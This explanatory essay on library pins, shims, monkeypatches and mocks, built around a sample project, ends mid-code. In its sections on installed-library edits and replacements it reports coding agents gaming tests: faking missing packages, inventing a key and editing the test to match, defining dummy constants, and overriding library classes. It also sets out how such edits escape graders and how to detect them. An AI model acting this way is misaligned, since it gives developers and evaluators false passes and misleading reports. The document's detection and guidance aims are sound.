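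A limit on a library's version can become unnecessary within hours. On 28 November 2024, HTTPX (2024) released version 0.28.0 of httpx, a Python library for web requests, and removed the `proxies` argument, which it had already marked as outdated. OpenAI's Python client still used the argument, so programs that relied on the client began to fail with an error. In the forum thread *AzureOpenAI client*, one user reported the failure after reinstalling packages without changing any version.

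Another post on the forum, *TypeError*, gives two remedies: upgrade the OpenAI client, or install `httpx<0.28`. OpenAI's *fix(client): compat with new httpx 0.28.0 release* (2024) shows that the client's developers fixed the problem on the day of the httpx release, and users confirmed that version 1.55.3 of the client worked. From then on, only people who couldn't upgrade the client needed to limit httpx. The maintainers of Haystack, a framework for building applications on language models, chose to require a newer client. Haystack 2.8.1 needs version 1.56.1 or later, which solves the incompatibility without holding back any library.

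Maintainers can't add a limit to a release they have already published, so some users have to set their own. On 20 August 2026, version 1.0.0 of Anthropic's Python library replaced httpx with a successor, httpx2. All existing releases of Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, allowed the new version but didn't support it. Pydantic AI's *pypi pydantic-ai 2.33.0* (2026), published the same day, told users to upgrade to 2.33.0, or to pin `anthropic<1` if they couldn't. An agent working in a project that can't upgrade Pydantic AI would be right to add that limit, since the release notes recommend it.

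### What a pin costs

A project that pins a library stops receiving that library's fixes. An upper limit is less strict, but it doesn't guarantee that fixes will arrive. One developer in *Dependency Smells in JavaScript Projects* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2020) remarks that minor releases often contain bug and security fixes that never reach the older series. If the maintainers of `langguess` stop working on version 1, `sorter` will keep the memory leak for as long as it keeps the limit.

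Javan Jafari and colleagues define a dependency smell as a recurring breach of good practice in managing libraries that harms a project, and pinning is one of the seven they describe. They found at least one pinned library in 52.2% of the 1,146 active JavaScript projects they examined. Of the seven developers who told them why they had switched from a range to a pin, five named a breaking change. One had spent a day on obscure test failures after an update without finding the cause. Pinning therefore often starts as a reasonable response to a real failure, even though the researchers class it as a smell.

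Security is another argument for pinning. If an attacker takes over a library and publishes a malicious release, a project that accepts a range of versions may install it automatically, but a pinned project won't. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) notes that the Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard project includes pinned dependencies in its 18 recommended practices. It also finds that npm projects have been moving back towards pins since about 2020. But according to its subtitle, defending against such attacks takes more than a project's own choice of versions. Pinning the libraries in a manifest still allows indirect dependencies to change. A lockfile fixes the versions of all dependencies for the project's own installs, even if the manifest keeps its ranges.

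Limiting a library's version can also cause conflicts with other packages, because a Python environment normally holds only one version of each library. If `sorter` requires `langguess<2` and another package in the same environment requires `langguess>=2`, the resolver can't install both. In the discussion *Any chance to loosen requirements on httpx?*, a user asks the maintainers of python-telegram-bot to relax their strict limit on httpx because it was making it harder for developers to keep the package up to date in Home Assistant, a home-automation system. A maintainer replied that they had set the limit because httpx had no stable release yet, but that they had used it since mid-2022 without any stability problems and were open to a looser limit.

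JavaScript projects often avoid such conflicts because npm can install several versions of a library side by side. This makes the installation larger because it contains near-identical copies of the same code.

Finally, developers tend to leave pins in place. Between mid-2014 and mid-2019, the projects in the study by Javan Jafari and colleagues changed a range to a pin 5,814 times and a pin back to a range only 1,640 times. The researchers didn't count pins that disappeared because a project stopped using the library, so the number still in place is somewhat lower than the difference between these figures. A pin gets harder to remove each year it stays. By the time the developers return to `langguess`, version 4 may be out, and they would then face three sets of breaking changes at once.

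### Library versions in agents' pull requests

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied which library versions agents choose in real projects. They used AIDev-pop, an existing dataset of pull requests (proposed edits that maintainers can accept or reject) from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Coding agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. The pull requests contained 117,062 changes to dependencies. Whenever one added a library or changed its version, the researchers checked whether the new version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

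| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or changed | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| With a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a safe version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, a safe version needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents did worse than people overall, fixing 826 vulnerabilities and introducing 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the two groups had the same tasks. The tasks seem to have differed, because the human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each and the agents' averaged fewer than two. If many of the people had set out to update their libraries, they would have fixed more vulnerabilities even without choosing versions more carefully.

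The study also can't show how much harm downgrades do. It groups upgrades and downgrades into one category, and 45% of the agents' changes added a library that the project hadn't listed before. So a vulnerable version may have come from a downgrade, an upgrade that didn't go far enough, or a new library.

The percentages reported by Singla and colleagues imply that agents added libraries about 24,000 times. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) covers the same collection of agents' pull requests, but only for four groups of programming languages. It reports only 2,128 new dependencies, 75.0% of which had a version requirement. The missing languages are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two teams probably counted different things.

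The comparison still gives an agent a practical reason to check published vulnerabilities before it writes a version number. A safe release was already available in most of the vulnerable cases, and a test suite would rarely have revealed the problem. The agents' vulnerable choices were also further out of date than people's, since more than a third of the agents' choices needed a major version upgrade to become safe.

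Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, to measure such choices. Each task would start from a fixed copy of a project and a reference date. The grader would apply the agent's edits, run the tests, and check the chosen versions for vulnerabilities known on that date. If a version had a known vulnerability, the grader would record how large an upgrade the project needed to remove it. Other tasks would test whether the agent uses a library the project already has before adding a new one. Each task would come in two forms, with and without the rules for choosing libraries, to separate the agent's ability to follow instructions from its judgement. So far DepDec-Bench is a design, with no results for any agent.

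### The marks of a good pin

Where the task leaves the version open, a pin can be a proper repair, provided that the next developer can see why it is there and when to remove it. For `sorter`, the agent could write:

```
dependencies = [
    "scikit-learn>=0.21",
    # langguess 2.0.0 returns "en-GB" where sorter expects "en"
    # (langguess issue 212). Remove "<2" once sorter has rules
    # for the new codes.
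    "langguess>=1.5.2,<2",
]
```

The restriction should exclude only the versions that the evidence gives reason to avoid. Here the maintainers changed the codes deliberately in version 2, so the agent excludes version 2 and later but still accepts a future 1.5.3. It has also raised the lower limit to 1.5.2, because otherwise the resolver could fall back to 1.4.0 and bring back the crash on empty messages. If the change had been a mistake in 2.0.0, `!=2.0.0` would have been enough. An exact pin is appropriate when someone needs to reproduce old results, or when tests have shown that only one version works.

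The reason recorded for a pin should include what goes wrong and in which version. In the December release notes for its Python client, OpenAI (2025) listed a pin of mypy, a Python type checker, with the words "mypy 1.18.1 has a regression, pin to 1.17". That is more detail than many pins come with, but a developer who wants to lift the pin would still have to find out what the regression was. JSON doesn't allow comments, so the explanation for a pin in `package.json` has to go in the commit message or a separate document.

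A link to the library's own issue lets the next developer check whether the problem still exists. Pytest-asyncio's issue 737 is a good example, since it appeared in the proposal for the limit and in the release notes for the limit's introduction and removal. If nobody has reported the problem yet, the agent can draft a report, but it should ask the developers before posting it publicly.

The condition for removing the pin should be one that a person or program can check. "Remove when possible" gives nobody a reason to act on any particular day. If the pin avoids a fault in a library, a bot can do the checking. Cogo and colleagues describe bots such as Renovate, which try a new version on a separate copy of the project, run the tests and report the result. In `sorter`, however, no release of `langguess` will make the limit unnecessary, because the developers have to write the new rules themselves.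 The agent should also add that work to the project's list of open tasks.

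## Editing the installed copy of a library

Instead of installing another version of a library, an agent can change the code of the version it has. Suppose it does this for the `en-GB` failure in `sorter`. It finds the responsible function in the installed copy of `langguess`:

```python
# .venv/lib/python3.13/site-packages/langguess/codes.py
def to_code(language, region):
    return f"{language}-{region}" if region else language
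```

It changes the last line to `return language`. On the next test run Python loads the edited file, and the test passes.

This edit lasts longer than a downgrade made with an install command, which the next `uv run pytest` would undo. uv leaves the edited copy alone because it is still labelled 2.0.0, the locked version. The edit disappears when someone deletes `.venv`, forces a reinstall or moves to another version. Until then, Git doesn't report it. The same is true of edits in `node_modules`, which JavaScript projects almost always configure Git to ignore.

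Sometimes even a reinstall doesn't remove the edit. To save disk space, some package managers keep each package in a shared cache and link to it from every project. With Bun, a JavaScript runtime that has its own package manager, editing a package's files in `node_modules` may therefore change the cached package. Other projects on the machine can then receive the edit, and a reinstall from the cache can bring it back. Running `bun patch` before editing avoids this by putting a separate copy of the package in `node_modules`.

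### One edit in four settings

Whether the test still passes depends on which copy of `langguess` it loads:

| Where the test runs | Copy it loads | Result | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's machine | The edited one | Pass | The developer |
| Continuous integration | A fresh one | Fail | Usually nobody |
| A benchmark that takes only the repository's diff | The benchmark's own | Fail | Anyone who believes the agent's report |
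| A benchmark that grades the container as the agent left it | The edited one | Pass | Anyone who relies on the score |

The developers see a passing test and an unchanged lockfile on their machine. If they later add rules for `en-GB`, those rules will never apply on that machine, because the edited library no longer returns that code. When someone rebuilds `.venv`, the old failure may come back, with nothing in the project's history to explain it.

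A continuous integration service normally installs the libraries from the lockfile into an empty folder, so the test still fails there. The exception is an agent that works inside the service, because many services can save time by storing the installed libraries after one run and restoring them for the next. If the agent edits `langguess` before the service stores it, the test can pass in later runs for the whole team.

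SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real GitHub issues, grades the agent's patch. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes how the evaluator applies the patch in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, and runs the tests there. The patch doesn't include the edit to `langguess`, so the test fails. The score is correct, but the agent had seen the test pass and may have reported success.

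A diff can also contain changes that the agent didn't make. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined 6,006 archived results and found 1,291 patches that touched certain test or packaging files. In 1,203 of them, the only such edits matched version pins that the benchmark's own install commands insert. The match relies on the text of the added lines, so it doesn't prove who wrote them. The paper also notes that removing parts of a patch doesn't undo changes already in the container's image, the saved files from which the container starts. If an edited library got into the image, grading only the diff would not remove it.

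In other benchmarks and training environments, the hidden tests run on the final state of the agent's repository, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). If they run in the agent's own container, they load the edited `langguess`. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, describes a harness (the software that runs the agent and its tests) that discards the agent's changes to test files and adds the hidden tests. This would leave an edited library in place. If developers use the score for training, the model becomes more likely to edit libraries again.

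### What agents have done

There seems to be no published count of how often agents edit installed libraries. The closest measurement is in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), which studies agents that need a library they can't get. Matter built two small projects that each required an invented package. One package was supposedly on a company server that the agent couldn't reach, and the other required a security certificate that the agent didn't have. The agent had to set up the project so that its tests ran and passed. Matter then tested the final state of the agent's container in a fresh container without network access.

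With no measures against cheating, the tests passed in all 16 runs with the model Qwen3.5-Plus and all 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna. No legitimate setup could have produced those passes. In the logs that Matter examined, agents wrote a stand-in for the missing package and installed it. Matter didn't review every log, so some agents may have changed the tests instead. Either way, a grader can miss a lot of cheating when it accepts the container as the agent left it.

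Matter added a security check to nonebot2, a real project from an existing benchmark, but left out the secret key that its test needed. The agent SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then made one up, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

A rule against stand-in packages helped only partly. When Matter added one to SetupX's prompt, 15 of 24 runs still faked the package, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one log, the agent recalled the rule and then created the package anyway, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Giving agents only a tool for reporting problems had no effect, because neither model used it. When Matter combined a direct rule with a reporting tool that ended the run, neither model cheated in any of its 16 runs. Telling an agent explicitly not to edit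 installed libraries and giving it an acceptable way to stop may therefore help, although nobody has tested that combination on such edits.

Public bug reports provide only anecdotes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of problems with coding agents' access to files, 205 of them from GitHub issues. Many concern deleted work or leaked passwords and keys. In one of the more relevant cases, a chief technology officer complained that the coding tool Cursor kept modifying restricted framework files, but it is unclear from the summary whether these belonged to an installed library.

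A user's post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor IDE agent made changes outside of the open directory*, describes a similar case. The agent was helping to debug an application's front end. When its first fix had no effect, it edited a separate server project without asking. As with the edit to `langguess`, the agent changed the code on the other side of the failing connection. But this is one user's account, and the server project was the user's own code rather than an installed library. The examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, involve replacing functions in memory rather than editing library files.

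Many library edits probably don't appear in bug reports. People complain when an agent deletes their files, but they have no reason to look inside `.venv` when the tests pass.

### Edits made to find a fault

Editing an installed library can help an agent investigate a failure. The agent can add a line to `langguess` that prints each code it returns, see `en-GB` in the output, and learn why `sorter` finds no matching rule. If it suspects a bug in a library, it can test a fix before proposing it to the maintainers. These edits are sound as long as the agent reverts them and its final result doesn't depend on them.

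Before the agent reports that the work is finished, it should run `uv sync --reinstall-package langguess` and repeat the tests. If a test that passed earlier now fails, the pass depended on the edit.

It is safer still to make the edit in a temporary copy of the project that has its own copies of the libraries, then delete it, because the agent doesn't have to remember what to undo. Zhong and colleagues link 28 of their reports to instructions that an agent lost when its software shortened the record of a long session. An agent could lose track of a temporary edit in the same way.

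### Carrying a fix to other machines

Sometimes a library is faulty and the project can't wait for a new release. For example, a project that had to use version 0.2.0 of front-matter could have corrected the typo in its installed copy, but every machine that installed the project would have needed the same correction.

npm now has a command for this. `npm patch add front-matter@0.2.0` unpacks a clean copy of the package into a temporary folder outside `node_modules`. The developer corrects the code there and runs `npm patch commit` with the folder's path. npm saves the differences in a patch file, `patches/front-matter@0.2.0.patch`, lists it in `package.json` and records its hash in the lockfile. Once the developer commits these files, a reviewer can read the fix like any other change. Every later install applies it, even if front-matter is an indirect dependency.

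By default, the install stops with an error if the patch no longer applies to the library's code, or if the project no longer installs the version the patch was written for. The developers can then adapt the patch to the new version with `npm patch update`, or remove it with `npm patch rm` if they no longer need the fix.

There are several other ways to carry a fix, and each needs some upkeep:

| Method | How the fix reaches other machines | Upkeep |
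|---|---|---|
| Patch file (`npm patch`, `pnpm patch`, `bun patch` or patch-package) | The project commits the differences, and each install applies them | Adapt or remove the patch when the library's version changes |
| Fork | The manifest points to one commit in a modified copy of the library's repository | Merge the maintainers' new releases and security fixes |
| Go's `replace` directive | A line in the manifest, `go.mod`, substitutes another copy of the library | Check the line at each upgrade, because one written for a single version does nothing for the next |
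| Cargo's `[patch]` section (Rust) | The main manifest, `Cargo.toml`, substitutes another copy, including for indirect dependencies | Keep the copy's version within the ranges that the project and its libraries accept |
| Vendored copy | The project's own repository contains the library's code | Bring in each new release by hand and watch for security warnings |
| Report to the maintainers | A later release of the library includes the fix | Follow the report, then upgrade and remove the local fix |

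The patch-package tool, an older add-on for npm, usually applies its patches through a script that runs after installation, so the fix is missing if someone installs with `--ignore-scripts`, a common security precaution. npm's own patching feature still applies patches in that case.

pip has no patch command, so Python projects more often use a fork or a vendored copy. The manifest should point to a specific commit of the fork, because the code on a branch can change. When an installer fetches a library from a repository, it also has to save the address in a file called `direct_url.json` beside the installed package. Anyone inspecting the environment can then see where the code came from.

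Patch files, `replace` and `[patch]` affect only the project that declares them. People who install that project as a library still get the faulty dependency. The developers of a published package must therefore include the corrected code in it, publish the fork under another name, or wait for the maintainers to fix the fault. Reporting the fault is worthwhile in every case, because only a fix in the library itself removes the need to maintain a workaround.

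None of these methods is a good way to keep the edit to `langguess`. A committed patch would make the change visible, but the maintainers introduced the new codes on purpose, so the team would have to maintain its own variant of the library just to avoid adding a few rules to `sorter`.

### Finding edited files

Checking the hashes in a lockfile won't reveal the edit, because they cover only the downloaded archives, and the agent changed a file after installation.

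Python has another set of hashes for the installed files. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Recording installed projects* specifies a folder for each installed package, such as `langguess-2.0.0.dist-info`. A file named `RECORD` in that folder lists the path, hash and size of every installed file. A short program can compare those hashes with the files on disk:

```python
from base64 import urlsafe_b64encode
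from hashlib import new
from importlib.metadata import files

for file in files("langguess"):
    if file.hash:
        digest = new(file.hash.mode, file.read_binary()).digest()
        if urlsafe_b64encode(digest).decode().rstrip("=") != file.hash.value:
            print("changed:", file)
```

After the agent's edit, this prints `changed: langguess/codes.py`. The `check_installed_files` function in the Python library distlib does the same check (Sajip, 2012). `pip check` won't find the edit because it only looks for missing libraries and incompatible versions.

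The check can miss some changes. `RECORD` usually has no hash for compiled Python files or for itself, and it has no entry for a file that the agent added. An agent that can edit the library can also edit `RECORD`. It might do so in good faith, because the guide requires a package that modifies its own installed files to update `RECORD`, so that a later uninstall removes everything. If the agent also updated the hash of `codes.py`, the program above would find nothing.

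A more reliable check is to download the locked version again, install it in an empty folder and compare the two copies. This also finds added files, and it works when `RECORD` is missing, as it can be for packages that a Linux distribution manages. The same comparison is useful for `node_modules`, because npm's lockfile has hashes for downloaded archives but not for individual installed files. If the project uses patch files, the fresh copy needs them too, or the comparison will report every approved fix as a change.

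Another approach is to record changes as the agent makes them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes, including those to files that Git ignores, until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 test tasks where a command had a hidden harmful side effect, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the change seemed to the agent to serve its goal, so it was up to the user to reject it. An edit that makes a failing test pass would probably look just as useful to the agent, so the user would have to spot `codes.py` in the list of changed files.

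## Replacing library behaviour while the program runs

An agent can also make `langguess` return `en` with a monkeypatch. This doesn't change the library's files, so comparing them with a fresh download shows no difference. The replacement code is usually in the project's own code, where Git tracks it and a reviewer can read it.

### How a monkeypatch works in Python

Suppose the function `to_code` is in the library's file `codes.py`, and the function that other programs call is in `detect.py`:

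```python
# langguess/detect.py
from langguess import codes

def guess(text):
    language, region = analyse(text)
    return codes.to_code(language, region)
```

To monkeypatch the library, the agent adds a few lines to `tests/conftest.py`, which pytest runs before the tests:

```python
# tests/conftest.py
import langguess.codes

def language_only(language, region):
    return language

langguess.codes.to_code = language_only
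```

The patch takes effect in three steps:

1. Python runs `codes.py` the first time something imports it and keeps the result in memory as a module object. Later imports in the same process get the same object.
2. In that object, `to_code` is only a name that points to a function. The last line of `conftest.py` makes it point to `language_only`.
3. When `sorter` calls `guess`, Python looks up `codes.to_code` at that moment. It finds `language_only`, which returns `en`, and the test passes.

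The patch works only because `guess` looks the function up through the module each time. Many files import a function directly instead, with a line such as `from langguess.codes import to_code`. That line gives `detect.py` its own name for the function. If the agent changes the name in `codes.py` afterwards, `detect.py` still points to the old function:

| How `detect.py` gets the function | Patch runs before `detect.py` loads | Patch runs afterwards |
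|---|---|---|
| `from langguess import codes`, then `codes.to_code(...)` | New function | New function |
| `from langguess.codes import to_code`, then `to_code(...)` | New function | Old function |

The agent often can't patch `to_code` in `langguess.codes` before `detect.py` imports it. Python runs the package's start-up file, `langguess/__init__.py`, before it imports `langguess.codes`, and that file commonly imports `detect.py`. The usual fix is to replace the name where the library uses it, here `langguess.detect.to_code`. If a patch has no effect, the agent should first check whether it replaced the name there.

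A patch that does work can affect more code than the agent intended. The process has only one `langguess.codes`, so every other library that uses it gets the new function too. If `mailclean` relies on the region to decide whether 03/04 in a message means 3 April or 4 March, it will no longer get one and may start misreading dates without raising an error. A second process that loads its libraries afresh won't have the patch unless it runs the same patching code, so `sorter` could use `en` in one process and `en-GB` in another.

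If a later release of `langguess` renames `to_code`, the plain assignment in the last line of `conftest.py` creates a new name that nothing uses, and Python doesn't raise an error. Pytest's `monkeypatch` is safer because by default it raises an error if the name doesn't exist. It also restores the original after each test, whereas an assignment in `conftest.py` stays in force for the whole run.

Replacing a class with a function can break type checks. If an agent replaces scikit-learn's `SVC` with a function that fills in `gamma="auto"`, calls to `SVC` still work. But an `isinstance` check that uses the replaced name raises a `TypeError`, because the name no longer refers to a class.

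### Replacing a class in Java

A Java project can replace a library's class by supplying its own class with the same full name, though a program can't normally reassign a library's method with one line of code. When Java needs a class, its class loader searches a list of folders and library archives, called the classpath, and takes the first class with the right full name. If the project's folder comes before the library on that list, Java loads the project's class, and the rest of the library uses it too.

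Here the order of the classpath matters instead of the order of imports. The build tool Maven puts a project's own code ahead of its libraries when it runs the tests. An application server, or another project that uses this one as a library, may use a different order that loads the library's original class instead. The same files can therefore behave differently in tests and in production.

The local class also has to provide everything the rest of the library needs from it. If the developers copied it from an older release, it lacks any method a newer release added, and the program fails when something calls that method. It also lacks every later fix to the original.

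### Replacements in the product and in the tests

The effect of a replacement depends on which programs load it:

| Where the replacement is | What the tests get | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| `sorter/compat.py`, which `sorter` imports | `en` | `en` |
| `tests/conftest.py` | `en` | `en-GB` |
| `sitecustomize.py` in the agent's `.venv` | `en`, on that machine only | `en-GB` |

A replacement in `sorter/compat.py` ships with the product, so the tests and the users run the same software. Whether or not the replacement is a good idea, a passing test is still evidence of what users will get.

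A replacement in `tests/conftest.py` applies only during tests, so the tests run on a version of the software that nobody will use. The test failed because of a real fault in `sorter`, which the patch hides but doesn't fix.

The method in the last row is the hardest to notice. Python runs a file called `sitecustomize.py` at startup if it finds one. Like any edit in `.venv`, this file stays out of the project's history. It is also outside the `langguess` folder, so checking that library's files won't reveal it.

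The same method works against graders that measure speed. METR has reported models that replaced the functions that timed their code.

### When a test should replace a library

Replacing something only in the tests is often legitimate. Suppose `sorter` fetches messages from a mail server and should try again if the connection fails. Testing this requires a server that fails twice and then works, which is hard to arrange with a real one. So the developers write a mock, a stand-in that behaves in a prescribed way during the test. Strictly, a mock also checks how the program uses it, and simpler stand-ins have other names, such as stubs and fakes, but many developers call all of them mocks.

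The retry test is sound because it isn't testing the mail server. Likewise, a test of `sorter`'s rules for English messages can use a mock of `langguess` that always returns `en`. But the mocked test will pass whatever the library does. After the upgrade to 2.0.0, it would still pass while British messages went unsorted, so the project also needs a test in which `sorter` calls the real `langguess`.

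Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a mock gives assurance only while it matches the real code, which keeps changing. A mock may therefore need updating whenever the library changes. For example, Luo and colleagues found that when the project 29k moved from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's library, its developers rebuilt the mock in a test to match the new client.

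The timing and content of a mock reveal a lot about its purpose. If an agent adds a mock to a test that has just failed after an upgrade, and the mock returns what the old version used to return, the mock has probably removed the only thing the test was still checking.

### Mocks in agents' commits

Hora and Robbes counted how often coding agents add mocks. They examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects on GitHub that contained configuration files for coding agents. They attributed a commit to an agent if it named one as author or co-author. Among commits that touched test files, 36% of the 11,035 by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the 158,326 others.

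Part of this gap comes from the projects the agents worked on. Among projects created in 2025, the study's counts give 34% for agents and 29% for everyone else. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors to the same project:

| Test commits that add a mock | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 36% | 26% |
| Projects created in 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| Median project with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
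| Median project with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |

They rate the difference within projects as negligible where agents made few commits and small where agents made many. So agents seem to add mocks somewhat more often, but the headline figures overstate how much of this is due to the agents themselves.

The study doesn't show that the additional mocks are bad. It detects mocks by looking for new names in the test code that contain words such as "mock", "fake", "stub" or "dummy". This method is fairly accurate, as 94 of 100 commits the researchers checked by hand contained mocks. But it counts a commit with one harmless stand-in the same as one that replaces much of the program. Hora and Robbes leave the quality of the mocks to future work.

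The study also doesn't separate mocks of third-party libraries from mocks of web services or of the project's own classes, or record whether a test was failing before the mock was added. So we can't tell from it how often agents use mocks to get past a library's breaking change.

Developers can tell agents what not to mock, but few do. In October 2025, GitHub's search found about 112,000 files named `CLAUDE.md`, which hold instructions for Claude Code. About 102,000 mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks. The instructions for browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser, forbid mocking anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits by agents with mocks in that project, two of which didn't seem to fall under the exception. It is hard to say how well the rule works without knowing how many such commits there would have been otherwise.

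### A stand-in for a removed module

The four conditions for a repair make some replacements easier to judge. They concern the task's scope, behaviour in real use, losses the tests don't cover, and disclosure.

In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make old projects work with current versions of their libraries and of Python or Java. One project was cerberus, a Python library that checks whether data follows given rules. Both its code and its tests used `pkg_resources`, a module that came with the packaging library setuptools until recent releases dropped it.

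Agents that were able to edit the tests switched the code to `importlib.metadata`, from Python's standard library, and changed the tests to match, although their instructions forbade test edits. When the researchers blocked these edits, the model Kimi K2.5 wrote a small compatibility shim, `pkg_resources.py`, that kept the original wording of the tests.

For a project that only looks up the version numbers of installed packages, a shim like this needs just two lines:

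```python
# pkg_resources.py
from importlib.metadata import PackageNotFoundError as DistributionNotFound
from importlib.metadata import distribution as get_distribution
```

When a program imports `pkg_resources`, Python searches a list of folders for a module of that name. If the project's folder is on the list, Python finds the shim there, and `get_distribution("cerberus").version` works as it used to.

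Kimi's shim meets the first condition. The task allowed changes to the project's source code but not to its library versions, and the shim is source code that doesn't change those versions.

Whether it meets the second depends on how the developers package cerberus. If the package still needs the shim but doesn't include it, the tests will pass in the project's folder but cerberus will fail on a user's machine. This is a realistic worry, because Lin and colleagues found other rescued projects whose clean installation lacked data or a program they needed.

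The shim is weakest on the third condition because other libraries may also import `pkg_resources`. On a machine with an older setuptools, Python uses whichever copy it finds first. If that is the shim, a library that expects the full module gets only the few functions that cerberus needed. Lin and colleagues found a similar clash in another rescue, where new code hid a method of Python's standard library and the project's tests didn't detect it.

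The shim is easy to disclose because it is a new file that any reviewer will see. The agent only has to explain in its report what the file is for and when it can be removed.

The shim is therefore a reasonable repair for someone who runs cerberus on its own. For a published package that people install alongside many others, it would be better to use `importlib.metadata` and update the tests. The static-analysis library Scalpel switched to `importlib.metadata` by changing only two lines of its own code. The rules of the experiment didn't let Kimi change the tests, so its choice of a shim reflects those rules as much as its judgement.

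### Placeholders for constants that had moved

*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) gave agents Python projects whose tests had started to fail after library updates. One project imported constants from pysnmp, a library for managing network devices. A newer release had moved them from `pysnmp.hlapi` to `pysnmp.entity.config`, so the import failed. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed several new locations, and when none worked, it defined dummy constants in the project. This removed the import error, but the tests didn't check whether the values were right.

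The agent kept the new version of pysnmp, as the task required, so its solution meets the first condition. But any code that passes one of these constants to pysnmp now passes a made-up value. If the constant selects how to encrypt messages to a router, the best outcome would be an error on the first connection. Fujii and colleagues warn that such a solution can put serious bugs into untested code. The agent's solution fails the second and third conditions, and reporting it honestly wouldn't change that.

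As with the cerberus shim, the agent supplied names that a library no longer offered in the old place. A proper shim passes each request on to code that does the old job, but the dummy constants only prevent Python from raising errors about the missing names.

The experiment made the right answer harder to find than usual. The agent had ten tools, which let it read and edit files, run the tests and search their output, but not run other commands or look anything up online. Its prompt asked for the smallest changes that made all the tests pass, and gave it no way to report that it was stuck. The person who checked that the task was solvable could use the web and had instructions to trace a removed name through the library's history.

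An agent with an ordinary command line should search the installed copy of the library and read the release notes. If it still can't find a constant, it should leave the import failing and say why. If the rest of the program has to run in the meantime, the agent can write a placeholder that raises an error when used, so that nobody mistakes it for a working value.

### An override that undid part of an upgrade

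After ArcadeDB upgraded the query engine Gremlin, an overflow that had been silent caused an error. Previously, adding 1 to the largest `long` wrapped round to the smallest, −9,223,372,036,854,775,808, and a test passed with that result.

Luo and colleagues describe how two agents, Codex and Copilot CLI, both using GPT-5.5, handled the upgrade from 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. Both added or modified a local override of `NumberHelper`, the library class that does this arithmetic, to keep the old result. Both failed because the hidden test expected the error.

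This breaks the first condition in an unusual way. The task required version 3.8.0, and the manifest could correctly list that version, but the program would still have added numbers as 3.7.4 did because the agents had, in effect, downgraded one of the library's classes.

The deliberate change in 3.8.0 also covers smaller numbers. According to Apache TinkerPop's *Class NumberHelper*, addition now moves to a wider number type when a result doesn't fit, and raises an error if there is no suitable type. An override that restored all of the old arithmetic would also remove this widening, so sums of smaller integers could wrap round again.

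Apache TinkerPop's bug report *TINKERPOP 2877* shows why users might want the error. A user added up a property across a graph, then separately for two groups that together made up the whole graph, and the two partial sums didn't add up to the total. The user suspected an overflow and asked for either an error message or a larger number type. If ArcadeDB kept the old arithmetic, its users could get wrong totals without warning, which would fail the second and third conditions.

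The agents' choice is partly defensible, because they couldn't see the new test and the old one required the wrapped number. Keeping a product's results stable during an upgrade is usually sensible, and if the library had changed its results by mistake, an override might have been a reasonable temporary fix. But the agents could read the upgrade guide, and it is hard to think of a user who wants a large negative number as the sum of two positive ones. Anyone who needs bigger totals can use the `BigInteger` type, which has no such limit and still works in 3.8.0.

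Apache TinkerPop's *TinkerPop Upgrade Information* (2025) explains how to get the old result for some other changes in 3.8.0. For example, `dateDiff()` now returns milliseconds instead of seconds, so a query can divide the result by 1,000. A query can also wrap `repeat()` in `local()` to make it work as it did in 3.7. Each workaround changes a single query and leaves the library as it is, so it is much safer than replacing a class that the whole program shares.

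Besides changing the test, ArcadeDB's developers had to adapt their own class for comparing Gremlin values, because it relied on an exception that the new version had removed. A project that keeps a local `NumberHelper` has to do the same kind of work at every upgrade.

### Writing a sound shim

A shim is sound if the developers keep it in one place, tie it to a library version, give it its own test and set a date for removing it. If `sorter` has to run with `langguess` 2 before it has rules for the new codes, the agent could write:

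```python
# sorter/compat.py
from importlib.metadata import version
import langguess

MAJOR = int(version("langguess").split(".")[0])

def guess(text):
    # langguess 2 returns "en-GB" where sorter expects "en".
    # Remove by 1 March 2027, when sorter should have the new rules.
    code = langguess.guess(text)
    return code.split("-")[0] if MAJOR == 2 else code
```

The rest of `sorter` calls `compat.guess` instead of calling `langguess` directly. This keeps the workaround in one file and leaves the library unchanged, so `mailclean` still gets the region it needs. A wrapper like this is better than a monkeypatch whenever the calls that need the old behaviour are in the project's own code.

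A monkeypatch is necessary only when the call to the old name is inside another library. In that case, the agent should put the patch in one function that the product runs at start-up, before importing anything that uses the old name. The tests should apply the patch through the same function, so that they run the same code as users.

The version check limits the shim to the release it was written for. If `langguess` 3 changes the codes again, `sorter` will receive them unaltered, and a failing test will show that someone needs to decide how to handle them. Without the check, the shim might keep truncating codes long after this was needed. A monkeypatch should also check that the function it replaces still exists.

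The shim's own test has to use the real library:

```python
# tests/test_compat.py
import langguess
from sorter import compat

def test_british_english():
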